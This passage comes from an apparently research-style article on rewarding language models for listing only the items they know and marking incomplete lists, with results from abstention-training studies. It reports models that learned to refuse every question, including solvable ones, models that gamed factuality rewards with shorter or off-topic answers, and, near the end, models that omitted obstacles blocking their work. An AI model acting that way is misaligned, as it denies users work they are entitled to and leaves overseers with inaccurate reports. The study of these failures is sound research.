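With these values, a model scores highest if it leaves out entries below one-third confidence, marks those between one-third and about 0.85 as guesses, and lists the rest normally. The short list scores 6 with a true notice, 5 without one, and 3 if it includes a false claim that only six papers exist. The padded list scores −6, but would have scored 5 with the four invented papers marked as guesses. A refusal scores 0, or −3 if it includes a false claim that the model knows no papers on the subject.

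To use the rubric:

1. Put the point values in the prompt, and run the test again without them to see what ordinary users would get.
2. Merge repeats and different versions of the same item before counting anything.
3. Look up every entry that isn't in the reference set. Decide in advance which details are minor, since a real title with entirely invented authors is usually a wrong entry.
4. Divide the total by *k* or *n*, whichever is smaller, so that five Olympic colours can earn full marks when the request was for 25. If a document contains no items, give an empty list 1 point. If the request was for "all" the items, with no number, divide by *n* and don't require a notice.
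5. Report the number of correct, wrong and unresolved entries beside the total, and how often the notices were true. On a sample of requests, estimate *m* and report the share of known items that the model listed.
6. Have a person label some answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and report agreement separately for each kind of verdict. Repeat this whenever the rules or the judge change, and don't rank two models unless the order holds under judges from different companies.

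## Training models to give part of a list and say so

A developer can also use points like those in the rubric as rewards in training. Nearly all research so far concerns questions with one answer, where the model either answers or says "I don't know". Nobody seems to have trained a model to list only the items it knows when a user asks for more, so any method for lists is still a proposal.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

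A two-valued reward gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A three-valued reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

In a common training method called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. Answers that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know", a reward with only two values gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from them. A reward with three values gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. The group's average is then −0.5, so "I don't know" becomes more likely. If the group instead contains a right answer and an "I don't know", the average is 0.5, so "I don't know" becomes less likely. The three-value reward can therefore train a model to abstain on questions it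 never gets right and to answer those it usually gets right.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table gives averages for CRAG and three other sets.

| Model and reward | Wrong, from memory | Correct, from memory | Wrong, with search results | Correct, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no extra training | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
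| Llama, two values | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, three values | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen, no extra training | 61.4% | 22.7% | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, two values | 70.6% | 28.6% | 50.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen, three values | 12.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% | 37.6% |

Models trained with the two-valued reward are the fairest baseline because they also had extra training. From memory, the three-valued reward reduced Llama's correct answers by about 6 per hundred questions and its wrong answers by 43. For Qwen, the reductions were 10 and 58.

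Rewarding Llama for saying "I don't know" reduced its correct answers more than its wrong ones. On CRAG with search results, raising that reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%.

### What a higher penalty costs

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) vary the penalty for a wrong answer in their version, Reinforced Hesitation. They first tested whether models would abstain if the prompt simply stated the penalty. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even when the stated penalty was 100 points.

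The researchers then trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of its answers were wrong. They report that any penalty of 1 or more cut this to below 2%. However, they also report that with a penalty of 1, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles and 95% of the answers it gave were right, which suggests about 4% were wrong. With a penalty of 10, under 1% were wrong. With a penalty of 20, the model refused every puzzle.

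Qwen3.5 4B, trained on hard competition mathematics, shows the cost more clearly.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Removing the first 5 points of wrong answers cost 1 point of correct ones. Removing another 3.5 points cost almost 25.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, using multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

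| Reward for abstaining | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The scoring explains much of this. An answer with confidence *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so when abstaining earns −0.5, answering scores better whenever *p* is above 0.25. A blind guess among four options already has a 25% chance of being right, and neither model ever abstained at this setting. When abstaining earned 0, answering every question would have given Granite a negative average score, because it was right less than half the time.

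Before this training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong when it could choose "I don't know". Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both figures by 17 points, a much worse tradeoff than in Wei and colleagues' tests. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little. But with the same reward, the two models abstained on 78% and 16% of questions, a gap far too large to be chance, so a developer can't copy a reward value from one model to another.

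### How training can end in refusing everything

A model that refuses every question scores 0, which is better than answering every question if the penalties for wrong answers add up to more than the rewards for right ones. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how a model can drift into refusing every question during training and stay there.

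If a model answers with probability *a*, the training update from the reward is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This factor is 0.25 at *a* = 0.5 and about 0.001 at *a* = 0.001. A model that almost never answers therefore gets almost no evidence that some of its answers would have been right. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the model appears to be improving.

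The drift also requires the model to have a tendency to refuse that applies across all questions, so that learning to refuse hard questions makes it refuse easy ones too. In one experiment, within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. The proofs cover simplified models, and ordinary language models don't meet some of their assumptions. Collapse isn't inevitable. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzle model refused 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

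GRPO can also cancel the penalty that a developer chose, because it usually divides each score by the spread of scores in the group. If seven of eight attempts are refusals and one is wrong, the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. When answers are rare, every penalty works like a penalty of 1. A model that should answer only when it is more than 90% confident then learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident.

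Che and colleagues train the model to always answer and state a confidence *c*. Part of the reward is 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stating 0.1 earns 0.91 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.27. The rest of the reward is for being right, since otherwise a model could earn the full reward by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. A program then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

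### Leaving the decision to a filter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, October 2026) train the model only to be accurate, with a two-valued reward, and then filter its answers by confidence instead of training it to abstain. Their best filter was a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

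They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without search. A model can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions, so they set the filter to let through as many answers as each rival method did. The table gives the average share of those answers that were wrong.

| Rival method | Rival | Filter only | Accuracy training, then filter |
|---|---|---|---|
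| R-Tuning (imitating "I don't know" on unknown questions) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (0 for abstaining) | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (another abstention reward) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The filter's advantage over TruthRL is small and comes from one model, Qwen3 8B. On the other two, TruthRL was slightly better on average. The filter's stronger advantage is that a developer can change how often the model answers by moving a threshold, without retraining. In eight of nine settings, raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 changed the share of questions answered by less than 5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues saw a larger effect on CRAG, where the same increase raised abstentions from 15% to 34%.

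Training one model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states has proved difficult. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried it, the model's abstention rate changed by 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B a random confidence threshold with each training question. The model hardly adjusted to the threshold and refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports finer control without an outside filter, but its model also chooses between answering and abstaining.

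A filter is easier to extend to lists because a program can apply it to each entry. But Zhang and colleagues tested only single answers, so we don't know how well a probe would sort the entries in a list.

### Why a list needs a different reward

Suppose a developer applies the three-valued reward to the ten-paper request and counts an answer as right only if it lists ten correct papers. The six-paper list then scores −1, as does the padded list unless all four guesses are real. A refusal scores 0. In a group with one of each, where the padded list is wrong, only the refusal scores above average, so the model learns to refuse instead of listing the six papers it knows.

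Counting an answer as right if it contains no false papers causes a different problem: it favors shorter lists. If each paper has a 95% chance of being right, a list of six has a 74% chance of containing no errors, a list of one has a 95% chance, and an empty list is certain to contain none.

Rewarding each entry separately avoids both problems. If a correct paper adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 1, the six known papers contribute 6 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 5.4 points on average, and the four guesses contribute 4 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −3.2.

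| Answer | Reward if only ten correct papers count | Average reward per entry, added up |
|---|---|---|
| The six known papers | −1 | 5.4 |
| Three of the six | −1 | 2.7 |
| The six and four guesses | almost always −1 | 2.2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The six-paper list now scores highest. Stopping at three papers lowers the score by 2.7 points, so the reward does not encourage the model to leave out papers it knows. The reward still needs a deduction for a missing or false notice.

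The closest test of such a reward used sets of software tools instead of facts. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B to choose which chemistry tools to call for questions that needed 3.15 calls on average. When the reward counted only recall, the model made 18.33 calls per question, half of them repeats, and usually reached the limit without answering. With rewards based on F1, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the right number. This supports penalising wrong entries, but the test did not include requests for more tools than the task needed.

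### Problems to expect with a reward per entry

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. When Jha and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to open mathematics problems, Granite almost never wrote "I don't know", and reinforcement learning alone did not change that. Short lists may be just as rare. In the reference studies, models returned 98% of the references requested, so a group of eight attempts might not contain a single six-paper list. The model would probably need to imitate some short lists first.

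A high penalty could also make the model drift back towards refusing. With a penalty of 3, the six papers earn 4.8 points and the four guesses lose 10.4. A model that still fills all ten places scores −5.6 on average, which is worse than refusing. It therefore seems safer to start with a penalty of 1, so that the padded list still scores above zero, and raise it once the model has learned to stop.

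Scoring the whole list with one total also penalizes the real papers along with the invented ones. *BALTO* (2026) instead gives each false token −1 and each true token the number of false tokens divided by the number of true ones. If every entry on the padded list has the same length, tokens in the four invented papers get −1 and those in the six real papers get about 0.67. A list with no false tokens gets no credit under this formula, so training a model to give six papers instead of three would still require a total for the whole list.

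### What happened when training rewarded only correct claims

Researchers have trained models on long factual answers, which, like lists, can be partly right. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise, and subtracted 0.2 if it had no detail beyond the minimum.

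That deduction was too small to keep answers long. A bare answer that is certain to be right scores 0.8, so a fuller one is better only if it has more than an 80% chance of containing no error. On LongFact, a set of questions that need answers of several paragraphs, Qwen3 4B's answers shrank from 22.6 claims each to 14.7, and the share of claims that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. Each answer therefore had about 6 fewer correct claims and 2 fewer false ones.

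On FActScore, which asks for biographies, Qwen refused about 30% of the requests. One of the paper's scores counts these refusals as correct, but the share of correct claims does not include them. The researchers found that models learned caution much faster than they learned to answer more questions correctly.

Many of the same researchers then tried to reverse the shortening. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a checklist of the points that a good answer to each question should cover. The combined reward added up 0.5 if the answer had no unsupported sentence, up to 0.4 for covering the checklist, and 0.1 if a judge preferred the answer to the original model's.

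| Model and reward | Answers with no unsupported sentence | Checklist covered | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
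| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, checklist only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

Training with the combined reward improved the original model in both respects, but lost much of the gain in support. In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became shorter so quickly that the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

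This reward would need changes to suit the moth list. If the checklist requires ten papers, each correct one adds 0.032 points, while the first false one subtracts 0.5. After six correct papers, a seventh raises the expected score only if the model's confidence in it is above 0.94. But once the list contains a false paper, further false ones don't lower the score. Penalizing each false entry avoids this problem.

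### True claims that do not answer the question

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* shows another way to game the reward. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward that can combine three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* *W*

*F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and *W* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over the original model's. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and relevance count.

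| Parts of the reward | Correct share of claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

The paper warns that rewarding precision alone makes answers much shorter, but in its own results the total number of claims fell by only about 12%, and the number of supported claims rose. The "+ 1" in the formula may partly explain this. With it, an answer with one true claim scores 1/2 and an answer with six true claims scores 6/7, so even the precision term rewards some length.

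The greater harm was to relevance. When someone asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The student's list could similarly include real but off-topic papers about moth pheromones, so the reward also has to depend on whether each paper is on the subject.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also prepares a checklist of facts in advance. It adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The penalty guards against filler but could encourage lists that stop too soon.

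A model can also keep a doubtful claim and mark it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics to flag uncertain steps, using only the correctness of the final answer. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong content improved, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no gain. Flagging individual claims scored 0.183, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while withholding whole answers scored 0.806. This study is the closest test of training a model to separate papers it knows from unverified leads, but steps in a proof depend on one another, unlike papers on a list.

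### Building the training examples

The following method is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of its parts on single questions, but not the whole method on lists.

The developer first measures which items the model knows, for instance by pooling several lists and checking each candidate in fresh conversations. The standard for counting an item as known has to be stricter than in *TruthRL*, which counted a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. By that rule, a paper that the model got right once in 256 attempts would belong on the list.

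The target answer contains the items the model knows and, if there are fewer than requested, an accurate statement that the list is incomplete. It should not include papers that fit the request but that the model doesn't know. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama to imitate correct answers whether or not it knew them, its rate of wrong answers from memory rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. Adding four unfamiliar papers to the target could similarly teach the model to produce titles it can't recall.

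The examples also need requests that the model can meet in full. Otherwise it may learn that every list should be short.

| Request | What the model knows | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three moth papers | Six | Three papers, no notice |
| Ten moth papers | Six | Six papers and "I can't recall any more with confidence" |
| Ten papers on climate change | Sixty | Ten papers, no notice |
| 25 colours of the Olympic rings | All five | Five colours and a statement that there are no others |
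| Three requests from an email | The one request it contains | One request and a statement that the email has no others |
| Ten names for a time zone | No fixed limit | Ten names |

Most importantly, the training data includes requests for both three and ten papers on the same subject, such as moths. A model trained only on the request for ten could learn to add a notice that its list is incomplete whenever someone mentions moths. When trained on both, it has to compare the number requested with the number it can name correctly.

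There is good evidence that the mix of training examples matters. Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to train a model to imitate "I don't know" responses to questions it couldn't answer. The model had solved 83% of a set of school mathematics problems before that training, but afterward it solved only 2% and refused 91%.

The best proportion of short lists in the training data is less clear. Jha and colleagues got worse results when about 60% of the answers to imitate were "I don't know" than when 30% were. But they chose the 30% at random and the 60% from the model's mistakes, so the proportion may not be the only cause. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, used reinforcement learning with about 60% unanswerable questions. Their models correctly abstained 14.7% more often on average and kept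 their ability to answer. A sensible start would be to make short lists a minority of the examples to imitate, then test whether the model still gives full lists when it can.

After imitation, the developer could use the reward per entry. That reward scores the papers the model lists, so unlike the list of known items, it stays current as the model changes. Wei and colleagues found that adding their earlier measurements of what the model knew to the three-valued reward didn't help. They think the measurements had gone out of date during training. New imitation examples would therefore need new measurements.

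### How current models differ

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

| Model and effort setting | Guessed when it did not answer correctly | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
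| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The test asks separate questions instead of requesting a set number of items, and nobody has shown that these rates carry over to such requests. If they did, GPT-6.2 Astra would invent two or three of the four missing moth papers, and Gemini 4 Argon would almost always leave out all four. A low rate doesn't show how many correct answers a model withholds.

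A model that leaves out items it can't supply also has to say so. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that has to summarise ten files and finds only nine can make the same mistake by returning nine summaries without comment. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions, so prompting can reduce the problem without further training.
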